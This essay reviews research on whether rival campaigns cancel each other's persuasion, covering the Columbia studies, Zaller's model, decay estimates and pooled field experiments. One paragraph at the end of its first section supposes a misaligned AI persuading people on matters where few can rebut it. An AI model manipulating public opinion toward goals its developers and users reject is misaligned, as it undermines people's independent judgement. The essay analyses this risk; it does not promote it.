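# Whether rival campaigns cancel each other's persuasion, and what a persuader without rivals could achieve

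## Small campaign effects and the claim that rival messages cancel

Political persuasion is the attempt to change how people vote or what they believe about candidates and policies. Campaigns spend heavily on it, and social scientists have tried to measure its effects since the 1940s, mostly in American elections. They have usually found that a campaign changes few votes, a conclusion known as the minimal-effects view.

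Campaigns may have small effects because rival messages cancel each other. If each side's messages move people by about the same amount in opposite directions, little change appears overall, however persuasive each side is on its own. If this cancellation claim is right, a persuader whose audience hears no effective answer, in an election or elsewhere, could have much larger effects than campaigns usually do. But cancellation is only one of several explanations for small effects, and most of the others do not depend on having an opponent.

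### From the Columbia studies to the present

The minimal-effects view goes back to a study of the 1940 presidential election in Erie County, Ohio, by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University. According to *Do the People Choose?*, an article in the magazine Lingua Franca, they interviewed a cross-section of the county every month for the six months before the vote and once after it. A second Columbia study followed voters in Elmira, New York, in 1948. Joseph Klapper's *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957) reports that reinforcement, which here includes keeping the opinion one already had, was about ten times as common as conversion in 1940 and nine times as common in 1948.

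Klapper, who worked at Lazarsfeld's research bureau, attributed the small effects to listeners and their social groups. People mostly choose messages they already agree with, and they reinterpret or forget much of the rest. They also belong to groups whose members think alike, and they risk the group's disapproval if they abandon its opinion. He thought the media could still change minds where these protections were missing. His main example was new issues, on which few people have a settled view to defend.

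His book *The Effects of Mass Communication* followed in 1960. Zizi Papacharissi, in *Uses and Gratifications*, points out that Klapper did not dismiss media effects altogether in the book and left room for indirect and long-term ones. The simpler idea that media effects are limited spread more widely. Elihu Katz, a sociologist who had worked with Lazarsfeld, wrote that Klapper's book "codified the field", and some 25 years after the last of the early Columbia studies he still described limited effects as the dominant model.

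For a long time the spread of television made little difference to this consensus. The Social Science Research Council, an American research body, complained in *Mass Communications and the 1976 Presidential Election* that most scholarly knowledge of the subject was some 25 years old and predated television's rise as a political instrument. In *Messages Received*, the political scientist Larry Bartels (1993) called the state of the research one of the "notable embarrassments of modern social science". Laboratory experiments had by then produced clearer effects. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) later noted that even the original Columbia data had only partly supported the minimal-effects reading. In *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, Iyengar and Simon (2000) called the conventional wisdom mistaken. They argued that researchers had focused too narrowly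 on vote switching, when campaigns also teach voters about the candidates, influence which issues voters care about, and change who turns out.

The narrower finding that campaigns have small effects on votes has held up better. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) report in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that simple models using only the state of the economy and whether the incumbent is running account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in US presidential results. They think sizable persuasive effects are very unlikely in real campaigns, and a pooled analysis of 49 field experiments supports this view.

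### The cancellation claim

We would expect elections to be predictable if campaigns persuade hardly anyone, but also if two rival campaigns persuade strongly and about equally well. Nickerson and Rogers mention that both sides in a presidential race always run substantial campaigns, so there is no record of a race in which only one side campaigned.

The political scientist John Zaller argued for the second reading in a 1996 essay, *The Myth of Massive Media Impact Revived*. Voters who follow politics closely tend to hear a great deal from both sides, while voters who ignore politics hear little from either. If close followers move 8 points towards one candidate because of that candidate's messages and 8 points back because of the rival's, while the inattentive move 1 point each way, both groups end up where they began. A researcher who compares them will find no difference and may conclude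 that the messages did nothing, although each campaign had a large effect on the close followers. Zaller concluded that mass communication often has large effects, which researchers miss because they seldom observe one stream of messages without the other.

Iyengar and Simon reasoned that if most campaigns contain offsetting messages, persuasion should be visible only where one candidate has a clear advantage in money or skill, which rarely, if ever, happens in the presidential races that scholars study most.

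Bartels is often cited alongside Zaller, but cancellation was a secondary point for him, and he meant something different by it. He used interviews with 758 Americans in February, June and September 1980, covering 37 opinions about Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan and the issues of the day. Survey answers contain a lot of random noise, because people asked the same question twice may answer differently without having changed their minds. After he corrected for this, the estimated effects of television news grew to averages of about 3 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the type of opinion.

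The correction also made people's existing opinions look much more stable. Only a little over a third of the information behind a voter's September opinions now seemed to have arrived since February, compared with more than 80% before the correction. So Bartels's main explanation for small effects, apart from poor measurement, was that voters had strong opinions before the campaign began and the news only occasionally contradicted those opinions sharply.

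Bartels added only near the end that many of the effects he had found made no difference to the result. Some reversed themselves over time. By June, regular viewers of network news had come to rate Carter's competence about 5 points lower than otherwise similar non-viewers did. Between June and September, viewing had an effect of about 4 points in Carter's favour, which nearly wiped out the earlier loss. Both estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 3 points. Other effects were similar for both candidates and so gave neither an advantage. This is a kind of cancellation, but the messages came from news broadcasts. Bartels did not measure the effects of Carter's or Reagan's campaign, so his data cannot show that the two campaigns offset each other.

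### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the early work relied on people's own reports of what they had seen or read, which are poor evidence. Iyengar and Simon describe experiments in which more than half the participants could not recall an advertisement about 30 minutes after watching it. People who follow a campaign also differ from people who ignore it in many ways that affect their vote. Three kinds of study try to avoid these problems.

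In a field experiment, researchers choose at random who receives a message in everyday life. For example, they might send a leaflet to a random half of the households on a list and later survey all of them. Because chance alone decided who got the leaflet, any difference between the two groups beyond sampling error was caused by the leaflet.

A survey experiment uses the same random assignment inside a questionnaire. Participants read a text or watch a video and then answer questions, usually straight away. This method is cheap and precise, but the researcher has secured the participants' attention, and they don't hear the other side's case during the study. Nickerson and Rogers suspect that studies that isolate one element of a campaign in this way overstate its effect amid the noise of a real one.

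In a natural experiment, the researcher does not control who sees the advertising and instead looks for an accident that determined it. Comparing places with more and less advertising is not enough, because campaigns choose where to advertise. In 1992, for example, Bill Clinton ran no advertisements in California because George Bush had already conceded the state. Exposure is closer to random when a television signal spills over a border into a state the campaign was not targeting. The more nearly random the accident, the more the study can be trusted.

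Studies usually report results in percentage points. If 50% of the people who received no message support a proposal and 51% of those who received it do, the effect is one percentage point, or one extra supporter for every hundred people. This is a net change, so it could mean that five people in a hundred moved towards the proposal while four moved away. In a two-candidate race, winning over one voter in a hundred from the other side turns a tie into 51 to 49, which is why campaigns pay for effects that scholars call minimal. The points on Bartels's scale are a different unit. They measure how far an average rating moved, which doesn't directly show how many people changed their vote.

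### Other explanations for small effects

The cancellation claim is that campaigns have large gross effects but small net effects. A campaign's gross effect is how far it moves opinion compared with that side staying silent. The net effect is the sum of all sides' effects. A small measured effect could have at least five other causes, and several may operate at once.

- People may have heard too much already. Late in a presidential race, one more advertisement may add almost nothing to what voters know about the candidates. This is saturation. It makes the marginal effect (the change produced by one more message) small even if the campaign as a whole has done a lot.

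- Voters may have fixed loyalties. Many know which party they prefer years in advance, and the label on the ballot, a party cue, tells them how to vote without further argument. Iyengar and Simon cite an analysis of the 1980 election in which attitudes from before the campaign accounted for almost 80% of the variation in vote choice. Campaigns may still have work to do here. *Priming and Persuasion in Presidential Campaigns* raises the possibility that they bring voting intentions into line with people's predispositions and with political conditions, which would help explain why polls swing so much before fairly predictable results.

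- The message may not get through. Even a faithful viewer of one network's evening news from January to October 1980 saw only about 15½ hours of presidential campaign coverage, by a count that Bartels cites, and some 10 of those hours dealt with who was winning. Inattention also dilutes experimental results. If half of the households throw a leaflet away unread, the average effect across all of them will be half of its effect on the readers.

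- The effect may fade before anyone measures it, or before election day. This is decay.

- The message may put some people off. Such backlash can hide real persuasion in an average, much as a rival's messages would, although only one sender is involved.

Which of these explanations is likelier depends on the type of study. In a field experiment during a live campaign, the rival's advertisements reach both the people who got the leaflet and those who did not. They push both groups the same way, so they do not by themselves erase the difference between the groups. If the leaflet shows no effect, the likelier reasons are saturation, loyalty, inattention, decay or backlash, unless the rival noticed the leaflet and answered it. But if an election result barely moves, two strong campaigns could have offset each other.

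### What changes when the opponent is gone

A persuader is uncontested when its audience hears little or no effective counter-persuasion (messages from the other side), either because the other side is silent or because nobody believes it. Rival messages then no longer cancel the persuader's, so the full gross effect should appear.

The other weaknesses would mostly remain without a rival. Saturation would ease to the extent that the rival had been supplying the messages, but one persuader can tire an audience of a subject alone. Decay might slow if the rival's arguments had been undoing the effect, but people would still forget. Backlash might weaken if nobody were suggesting objections. Inattention would hardly change, and loyalties can persist even when nobody is arguing for them. Klapper mentions German and North Korean soldiers who resisted American propaganda for as long as their units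 held together and became open to it once the units broke up. He traced their resistance to the group around them, so defeating their arguments would not have ended it.

Klapper also warned against reading too much into the success of one-sided messages. He accepted that "monopoly propaganda", which nobody opposes, is widely effective, but he thought it could exist only for views so widely approved that no serious opposition had formed. This is too strong as a general rule, since a government that controls the broadcasters can keep an unpopular message unopposed. But where speech is free, some unopposed messages succeed because the audience was ready to agree, which is also why nobody opposed them.

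The question also arises for artificial intelligence. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might try to persuade people on a matter where few could argue against it well, or where those who could disagreed with each other. The cancellation claim implies that it would then have large effects, but its audience's loyalties, inattention and forgetting might keep those effects as small as the ones seen in election campaigns.

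## How opposed messages add up

A little arithmetic shows how much an unopposed persuader could gain if the cancellation claim is right, and why evenly matched campaigns reveal so little about it. Suppose that side A campaigns for a proposal and side B against it. The average voter gets *a* messages from A and *b* messages from B. In the simplest model, the effects of the two campaigns add together:

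support = baseline + g(a) − g(b)

The baseline is the support the proposal would have if neither side sent any messages. The function g converts a number of messages into percentage points. It starts at zero and rises more slowly with each additional message, because voters usually learn less from the twentieth advertisement than from the first. Both sides have the same g, so equal numbers of messages are equally persuasive.

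- A's gross effect is g(a).
- The net effect is g(a) − g(b).
- The marginal effect of one more message from A is g(a + 1) − g(a).

As an illustration, let g(x) = 2 × ln(1 + x) percentage points, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is an invented formula that keeps the sums easy.

| Messages from A | Messages from B | Net effect (points) | A's gross effect (points) | Effect of one more message from A (points) |
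|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 6.1 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.09 |

Only the net effect depends on B.

The numbers in the last column are small because of saturation. A's first message adds 1.4 points, and the twenty-first adds 0.09. To gain one more point, A would have to send about 14 more messages, even with no opponent.

Changing the 2 in the formula to 0.02 makes hardly anyone persuadable. With 20 messages on each side, support still stays at the baseline, as it did when both campaigns were strong. The two versions differ only when the campaigns are unequal. If B falls silent, A gains 6.1 points in the strong version and 0.06 in the weak one. Testing one extra message would do little to distinguish them, because even in the strong version its effect is only 0.09 points, and an experiment on a yes-or-no question would need over four million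 people in each group to detect that reliably.

Researchers often use logarithms like these. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) uses the logarithm of one plus the number of times an average household saw Republican advertisements, minus the same quantity for Democratic ones. The logarithmic shape is an assumption, and randomized experiments are needed to measure how flat the curve gets in practice. Twenty messages a side is not extreme. By the paper's count, the two candidates together bought close to 40 advertisement viewings per person per day in the most contested states late in the 2000 presidential race.

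### Adding decay

The formula so far assumes that the effects of messages don't fade. Hill and colleagues matched about 12,000 interviews from the autumn of 2000 with the advertising in each person's area. They estimate that an advertisement's effect on voting intentions in the presidential race halved in about four days, though the estimate ranges from 2 to 11 days depending on the type of curve they fit. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, the effect halved in one or two days.

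They explain the decay by how people form opinions. Some people keep a running tally of a candidate and update it with each message, so their opinion can outlast their memory of the message. More often, people put an opinion together from whatever they can recall when asked, and that opinion changes once they forget.

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) found similarly fast decay in a Texas experiment. The researchers worked with the governor's 2006 re-election campaign, which randomly assigned when television advertising began in each area and how much of it ran. According to figures quoted by the Washington Monthly (2012), enough advertising for the average household to see ten spots raised the governor's vote share by 4.73 points in the week it aired. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, effectively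 zero.

With decay, the net effect is the sum of each day's g(a) − g(b) multiplied by the share that survives until the vote. If the half-life is a steady four days, 84% of an effect remains after one day, 30% after a week and 9% after two weeks. Equal numbers of messages then no longer guarantee a tie. If each side sends all its 20 messages in a single day, B a week before the vote and A on the day of the vote, B's effect shrinks to 1.8 points and A finishes 4.3 points ahead.

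Decay also limits a persuader without rivals. If A wins 6.1 points and then stops, only about half a point is left two weeks later. A can hold its gains by continuing to send messages, and Hill and colleagues suggest that wartime propaganda and long-running party conflict keep opinions in place this way. But if 16% of the effect fades every day, the total effect of constant daily messaging levels off at about 6.3 times one day's effect.

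This ceiling would be higher if some of the effect were permanent, and there is evidence that some of it lasts. Between 5% and 10% of the impact of the 2000 presidential advertisements seems to have survived for six weeks. If the impact had kept halving every four days, less than 0.1% would have been left. Over years of one-sided messages, remainders of that size could add up to a large effect. The 2006 races showed no such remainder, but few of them had enough early advertising to reveal one.

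### Replies that weaken a message

Simple addition assumes that A's message has the same effect whether or not voters have heard B's. But a good rebuttal from B may make A's argument less convincing as well as supply an argument for B.

Suppose that hearing the other side halves the effect of every message. With 20 messages each, A and B move people by about 3 points instead of 6.1, and the net effect is still zero. If B stops sending messages, A gains 6.1 points, as in the additive model. Half of that gain comes from the end of B's opposing influence, and half from A's messages regaining their full effect.

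This matters for how we read experiments. In the additive model, one more message from A adds 0.09 points whether or not B is campaigning. In the halving version it adds about 0.05 while B is campaigning and 0.09 after B stops. A field experiment in a two-sided campaign would then understate what the same message could do unopposed. (Listeners may also draw conclusions from B's silence itself, which is a question for models of strategic disclosure.)

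Iyengar and Simon describe an experiment on the 1994 race for governor of California between Pete Wilson and Kathleen Brown. Participants who saw no advertisements preferred Brown by 12 points, while those who saw only a Wilson advertisement about crime preferred Wilson by 13, a swing of 25 points. Adding a Brown advertisement about the economy produced a tie, but adding one about crime only reduced Wilson's lead to 12. Matching an opponent message for message therefore does not guarantee that the effects cancel.

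The experiment cannot show whether a reply also weakens the message it answers, because no group saw a Brown advertisement by itself. Her economic message might have had a 13-point effect with or without Wilson's.

### Who hears both sides

Voters differ in how much of a campaign they hear, and Zaller built this into a model of opinion change before his 1996 essay. He applied the model to American opinion on the Vietnam War in *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991) and developed it further in his book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In the model, two opposing streams of messages reach the public, and each message has to pass two steps before it can affect an opinion.

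1. Reception. People are more likely to receive a message if they follow politics closely or if the message is intense, meaning loud and frequent.
2. Acceptance. People tend to accept messages that fit their values and party loyalties and to reject the rest. Those who follow politics closely are better at noticing a bad fit.

When people give an opinion, they roughly average the accepted messages that come to mind. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is therefore the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received.

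Suppose voters without strong leanings accept half of the messages that reach them. Campaign A sends many messages and campaign B sends few. All the numbers are again invented.

| Attention to politics | Receive A's message | Receive B's message | Accept A's message | Accept B's message | Difference in A's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| Middle | 60% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
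| High | 90% | 80% | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

Moderately attentive voters shift the most, because many of them hear A's messages but miss B's. Zaller calls this difference in exposure a reception gap. The most attentive voters accept more of A's messages than other voters do, but they also hear nearly all of B's. If B sends no messages, A's advantage stays at 5 points among the least attentive voters but rises to 30 among the moderately attentive and 45 among the most attentive.

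That last figure is too high for a real electorate, because attentive voters often have strong leanings. If they dislike A's position and accept only a tenth of A's messages, A wins over 9% of them instead of 45%, even when B is silent.

But this resistance may depend on B's messages. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, explain that in Zaller's theory people can resist an argument only if they know how it bears on their values, which they learn from cues such as a trusted politician's objection. Without objectors, for example when all party leaders agree, people may accept messages they would otherwise have rejected. In this way, B's messages could weaken A's as well as offset them.

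Zaller (1992) warns in *Two-sided information flows* that political communication is often heavily one-sided for a while but rarely stays completely one-sided. Even during the Iran–Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, some Republican senators defended President Reagan, which may have limited the damage to his popularity.

The evidence for the two steps is mixed. Dobrzynska and Blais tested them on Canada's 1988 election, when the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States and media coverage was balanced overall. Reception worked roughly as Zaller expected. Among the third of voters who knew most about the campaign, 65% could say where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the third who knew least.

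Among people who had received the messages, the better informed were no better at matching their opinion of the agreement to their values and party. Among those inclined to oppose the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell by 0.66 for the least aware and by 0.55 for the most aware. These estimates are for the extremes of the awareness scale, so their similarity is more trustworthy than their size. Still, they suggest that a balanced campaign can greatly change the opinions of a large group.

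In *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, Enns (2007) also questions the reception step. He argues that opinions respond to each side's share of the messages people receive, and hardly at all to the number. Suppose 20 liberal and 10 conservative messages are in circulation. Someone who receives a tenth of them gets 3 and someone who receives nine-tenths gets 27, but in both cases two-thirds are liberal. Consistent with this, Enns found that the most and least informed Americans changed their minds about Vietnam and defence spending at the same times and in the same direction.

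When both sides send many messages, the logarithmic formula gives much the same answer as Enns's theory. It can be rewritten as 2 × ln((1 + a) ÷ (1 + b)), where a and b are the number of messages each side sends, so the net effect depends almost entirely on the ratio of a to b. With 40 messages against 20, the net effect is 1.34 points, hardly more than the 1.29 for 20 against 10.

The two approaches give different results when opposition is very weak. If A sends 20 messages and B sends one, A's share falls only from 100% to 95%, but in the logarithmic model B's single message takes away 1.4 of A's 6.1 points, almost a quarter. A few critics could therefore matter a good deal or very little, depending on which approach is more accurate.

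In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, written twenty years after his book, Zaller (2012) still thought the core of his model was sound but believed he had overstated how much political leaders shape opinion. He gave racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes as examples of attitudes that leaders cannot easily change and often choose to follow. He also accepted evidence that loyal partisans adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. If so, g could be large for survey answers and close to zero for votes, and the loss of an opponent would change the polls more than the election.

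### Why rivals match each other's effort

Balanced campaigns provide so little information about g that it would help to study many unbalanced ones, but candidates have good reasons to avoid falling far behind. If A has sent 20 messages and B only 5, B's next message is worth 0.31 points and A's is worth 0.09, so at equal prices B gets more than three times as much for the same money. Parties and donors also have reason to fund both campaigns in close races and neither in safe ones, because one point can decide a tied race but is useless to a candidate who trails by 40.

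Rivals also tend to spend at the same time. Acharya, Grillo and colleagues, in *Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests*, modelled two candidates with fixed budgets whose spending has diminishing returns and effects that decay. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing plans alone, the two candidates spend the same share of their remaining money as each other in every period, and both spend more as election day approaches.

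They compared this with television spending in 601 American races for Congress and governor. The shares of their budgets that the two candidates spent in a given week were within 10 percentage points of each other 80% of the time. Some of this agreement is automatic, because three months before the vote both candidates typically spend only 2% or 3% of their budgets in a week. But the figure was still 75% over the last six weeks.

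Two candidates who spend equal shares of their budgets still spend different amounts if their budgets differ. In the races for governor, the average gap between the two candidates' spending was over half of the average total for a race. These figures leave out the most one-sided contests, because Acharya and colleagues excluded races in which one candidate spent nothing for more than half of the period.

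Simple comparisons of spending and votes are therefore misleading. Imagine two incumbents in the illustrative model. One has a safe seat with a baseline of 65%, and each side sends 2 messages. The other has a baseline of 52%, and each side sends 20. Both incumbents end up with their baseline share of the vote. The second incumbent's 18 extra messages gained 3.9 points, but the challenger's extra messages cancelled that gain, so the seat remained as close as it was at the start. A researcher who plots votes against spending will find that the incumbent who sent 18 more messages did 13 points worse, and may wrongly conclude that campaigning backfires.

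*Equilibria in Campaign Spending Games* (Erikson and Palfrey, 2000) analyses campaign spending in elections to the US House of Representatives. In their model, how close the candidates expect the race to be affects how much both of them spend, so spending is partly a result of the expected vote as well as a cause of the actual one.

Comparing only seats that were equally close at the start would remove part of the bias, but the challenger's matching effort would still hide the incumbent's gains. Also adjusting for the challenger's spending works only if the two sides sometimes spend different amounts. If *a* always equals *b*, then g(a) − g(b) is zero for every g, and no number of elections will show how persuasive either side is.

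Gerber and colleagues avoided this problem in Texas by using random assignment. Hill and colleagues had to rely on changes in the amount of advertising during ordinary campaigns, including the lulls at weekends.

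## What randomized experiments inside two-sided campaigns found

Random assignment avoids the problem of matched spending. Researchers and campaigns have run dozens of randomized experiments during American elections while both sides campaigned as usual. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 studies, most of them randomized. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate near a general election is zero.

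They also argued that rival campaigns cannot be hiding the effects by cancelling them. This argument rules out the simplest version of the cancellation claim, but it doesn't establish how much a whole campaign achieves or how well the same messages would work unopposed.

### Forty earlier studies and nine new ones

Kalla and Broockman first collected every study they could find, published or not, that credibly measured how mail, phone calls, home visits, leaflets, television or online advertising affected Americans' views of candidates. In each of the 40 studies they found, a real campaign had chosen the message and which voters to target.

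Their best guess from these studies is that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800, or 0.13 percentage points. They think the evidence allows for at most 1 in 175, or 0.57 points. People may misreport their votes in surveys, but experiments that used precinct results found a similar average effect, −0.02 points.

The evidence on personal contact was thin. The average effect across eight studies was −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, which is compatible with a small benefit or a sizable backlash. But doorstep conversations seem to be the best way to get people to vote, so they might also be the best way to change their minds. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more studies, seven of them randomized experiments, in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organization that mostly backed Democrats in these races.

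1. The organization invited voters by mail to take online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that they would not connect the surveys with a later visit.
2. Canvassers visited the people who had answered. Chance determined whether a household got the persuasive script or a placebo script, and the two scripts were identical until the right person had come to the door.
3. The organization then surveyed again everyone its canvassers had reached, whichever script they had heard.

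The placebo let the researchers compare people who had heard the pitch with similar people who had opened the door and heard something else. Without it, they would have had to compare all the households on each list, because people who answer the door differ from people who don't. Including the many households where nobody was in would have diluted the measured effect.

Following the persuasive script, canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. In the four experiments with results from the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was about −0.25 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. When the old and new studies are combined, the estimated effect of personal contact near an election is 0.58 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 1.7). For mail, leaflets and advertising, the estimate is 0.28 points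 (−0.3 to 0.8).

Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation. The same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, and it increased turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in the 2016 general election.

### Early effects that disappeared

Campaigns can persuade people in a general election if they start early, but the effects do not seem to last. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured the effect of early contact twice. Three of them also tested the same kind of contact closer to the election. The numbers are percentage points.

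| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor of Texas, 2006 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, US Senate seat in Ohio, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Decay can explain the third column, but not the fourth, because the late messages had hardly any time to fade. Simple offsetting cannot explain it either. If rival messages only pushed voters the other way, a message in October would have the same immediate effect as one in August. If late messages really are weaker, voters may have heard enough by then, or their party loyalties may have begun to matter more. The other side's arguments may also have made each message less convincing.

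The pattern rests on few studies, and only the effects in the second column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The late television estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the true effect could be as large as 4 or 5 points. Kalla and Broockman report that the early and late effects clearly differ only in Ohio, and the late result there comes from comparing canvassed and uncanvassed voters over time, which needs stronger assumptions than an experiment.

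The early results also come closest to showing persuasion without much opposition. Effects of 3 to 6 points are large for a general election. But August and October audiences differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference in effects to the rival campaigning less in August.

### Why an opponent cannot hide the effect of one visit

A rival campaign doesn't know which voters a canvasser has tried to persuade, so in an experiment its advertising reaches both those voters and the control group, and leaves any difference between them intact. Kalla and Broockman found no difference on average. They inferred that contact near a general election has no average effect, so the opponent has no effect to cancel.

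This reasoning holds for a single visit, but the cancellation claim is about whole campaigns. Voters in the control group missed one visit but still got the same side's television advertisements and mail, so the experiment measures a marginal effect. In the logarithmic example, the marginal effect was 0.09 points, although the campaign's gross effect was 6.1 points. Kalla and Broockman's best guess of 0.13 is therefore consistent with a powerful campaign that has saturated its audience.

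Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that most of the experiments measured one contact, and that many effects too small to detect could together matter in a reasonable number of elections. For example, if each of 30 contacts added a tenth of a point, the campaign would gain 3 points, but the effect of any one contact would be too small to detect even by pooling the experiments.

The experiments also leave the opponent's messages in place, so if those messages make a campaign's own message less convincing, the experiments understate what it could do unopposed. They measure what economists call a partial-equilibrium effect, the effect of changing one thing while everything else stays the same. Kalla and Broockman consider this a strength because they wanted to isolate one campaign's contact, but it limits what the experiments can show about what happens when the opponent disappears.

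They attribute the null results partly to the opposing campaign. They cite framing experiments, in which a message works by making one consideration seem more important than others, and in which hearing both sides often removes the effect. On this account, rival messages help keep effects small by weakening each other, rather than by moving voters back and forth by equal amounts.

### Whether voters had already heard enough

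Kalla and Broockman give two reasons to doubt that saturation explains their results. One is that home visits are fairly rare. On election day in 2016, they asked 5,446 people which kinds of campaign contact they remembered. Among those Working America had not canvassed, 24% recalled any contact in person, while 92% recalled television ads and 75% recalled online ads. For most people, a canvasser's visit would have been the first, and a first visit should work if repetition is the only problem.

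But memories of visits are unreliable. Only 38% of the people whom Working America had canvassed recalled any contact in person, so many of the others had probably forgotten a visit too. More importantly, voters whom no one has canvassed may already know everything a canvasser would tell them. Almost everyone had seen television advertisements, and the news covered the candidates for months. The survey is therefore evidence that voters had not received too many visits, but it shows little about whether they already had too much information.

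Kalla and Broockman think that by election day, voters have probably taken in all the information about the candidates that they care to retain. This is a form of saturation, although most of the information may come from the news. Even without an opponent's advertisements, a persuader would still face voters who had learned about the candidates from other sources.

Their other reason is that contact persuades people in primaries and in ballot measures, where voters decide directly on a policy. The pooled effects are clearly positive in both, even though most of these contests were competitive, so opposition alone does not reduce persuasion to zero.

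But voters hear far less from the campaigns in some competitive contests, such as a primary for county commissioner, than in a presidential election. One of the studies did come from a very expensive primary, the 2002 Democratic contest for governor of Pennsylvania, in which the two sides spent nearly $30 million. Mail and phone calls there had an estimated effect of 2.3 points with a standard error of 3.8, which is too imprecise to show whether persuasion still works when both sides spend heavily.

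### The role of party labels

General elections also put a party label next to each name, unlike primaries and ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman think this cue is a large part of the explanation. Americans' policy views now line up closely with their party, so a campaign can show fewer voters a reason to defect. Voters who follow the label usually make the choice they would have made after studying the candidates.

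Their North Carolina experiment allows an unusually close comparison of different races. In the autumn of 2016, canvassers talked to voters about the races for president and US Senate, then left leaflets about the governor's race and a nonpartisan election for a seat on the state Supreme Court. The leaflets raised support for the recommended court candidate by about 9 points, with a standard error of 4. They raised support for the Democratic candidate for governor by 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The conversations about the presidential and Senate races had no clear effect.

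The same canvassers reached the same voters on the same visit, so differences between audiences cannot explain the results. But the court race differed from the governor's race in more than its lack of a party label. Voters had probably heard much less about the judges than about the governor, so the leaflet gave them more new information. They may also have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

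The leaflet about the governor's race attacked the Republican incumbent over a law that barred transgender people from using bathrooms matching their gender identity, and over what that law had cost the state. Black voters who received it moved towards the Democrat, while white voters moved away. This backlash lowered the average effect, and Working America then took many white voters off its list.

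Large offsetting reactions of this sort seem to be uncommon. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for them in 59 survey experiments during the 2016 presidential race. Over 29 weeks, they showed 34,000 people either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then immediately asked them about the candidates. The campaign advertisements moved candidate ratings by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The change in voting intentions was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted about equally, and attacks worked about as well as praise.

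Coppock and colleagues also compared battleground states, where both campaigns concentrate their advertising, with the rest of the country. If existing messages from both sides weaken each new one, an advertisement should have less effect in a battleground state. The estimated effect on voting intentions was 1.7 points smaller there, but the standard error was 1 point, so the difference could easily be chance. The effect on how people rated the candidates hardly differed between battleground states and the rest of the country.

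### What voters already know about a candidate

Voters could be hard to persuade because they are strongly loyal or because they already have plenty of information. If loyalty is the obstacle, information about either candidate should make little difference, whereas well-informed voters should respond more to information about the candidate they know less well. Researchers call the second explanation quasi-Bayesian, after Bayes' rule in probability theory, under which new evidence changes a belief less when there is already a lot of evidence behind it.

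Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested the two accounts with 291 messages and 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Voters were easier to persuade with information about Joe Biden, the less familiar candidate. According to Grossmann's interview with Kalla, *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, specific facts about Biden were especially persuasive. Party loyalty therefore did not completely prevent persuasion, even in a presidential race.

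When Kamala Harris ran against Donald Trump, Broockman and Kalla advised Democrats in *What's better than calling Trump weird?* not to concentrate on attacking Trump, because voters had been hearing about him for almost ten years. They based this advice on tests of dozens of messages on over 100,000 people.

A much larger set of advertisements fits the same account. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 survey experiments that campaigns had commissioned from the testing company Swayable. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements, all for Democrats or against Republicans, on more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had every relevant experiment in the company's archive, so campaigns could not have held back the disappointing ones.

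On average, watching one advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and by 1.2 points in that year's races for lower offices, where voters usually know less about the candidates. The average in 2018 was 2.3 points, but that figure is the least certain because people who had not seen a campaign advertisement were more likely to answer "no opinion", and the analysis excluded those answers.

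Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside surveys. But even when people do watch a presidential advertisement, fewer than one in a hundred, on balance, change their minds, which suggests that inattention is not the main problem for presidential campaigns.

New information can still persuade voters late in a campaign. Before the 2008 US Senate election in Oregon, an organization that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it. Many of these voters didn't know that the Republican incumbent often disagreed with them. Kalla and Broockman estimate that a mailer correcting this mistake had an effect of 3.9 points. They warn that the result could be a fluke, and that few campaigns can repeat the method because most voters don't answer such surveys.

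Experiments can also help a campaign find receptive voters. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, Working America gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race by choosing whom to visit based on its earlier experiments rather than on polls, experience and intuition.

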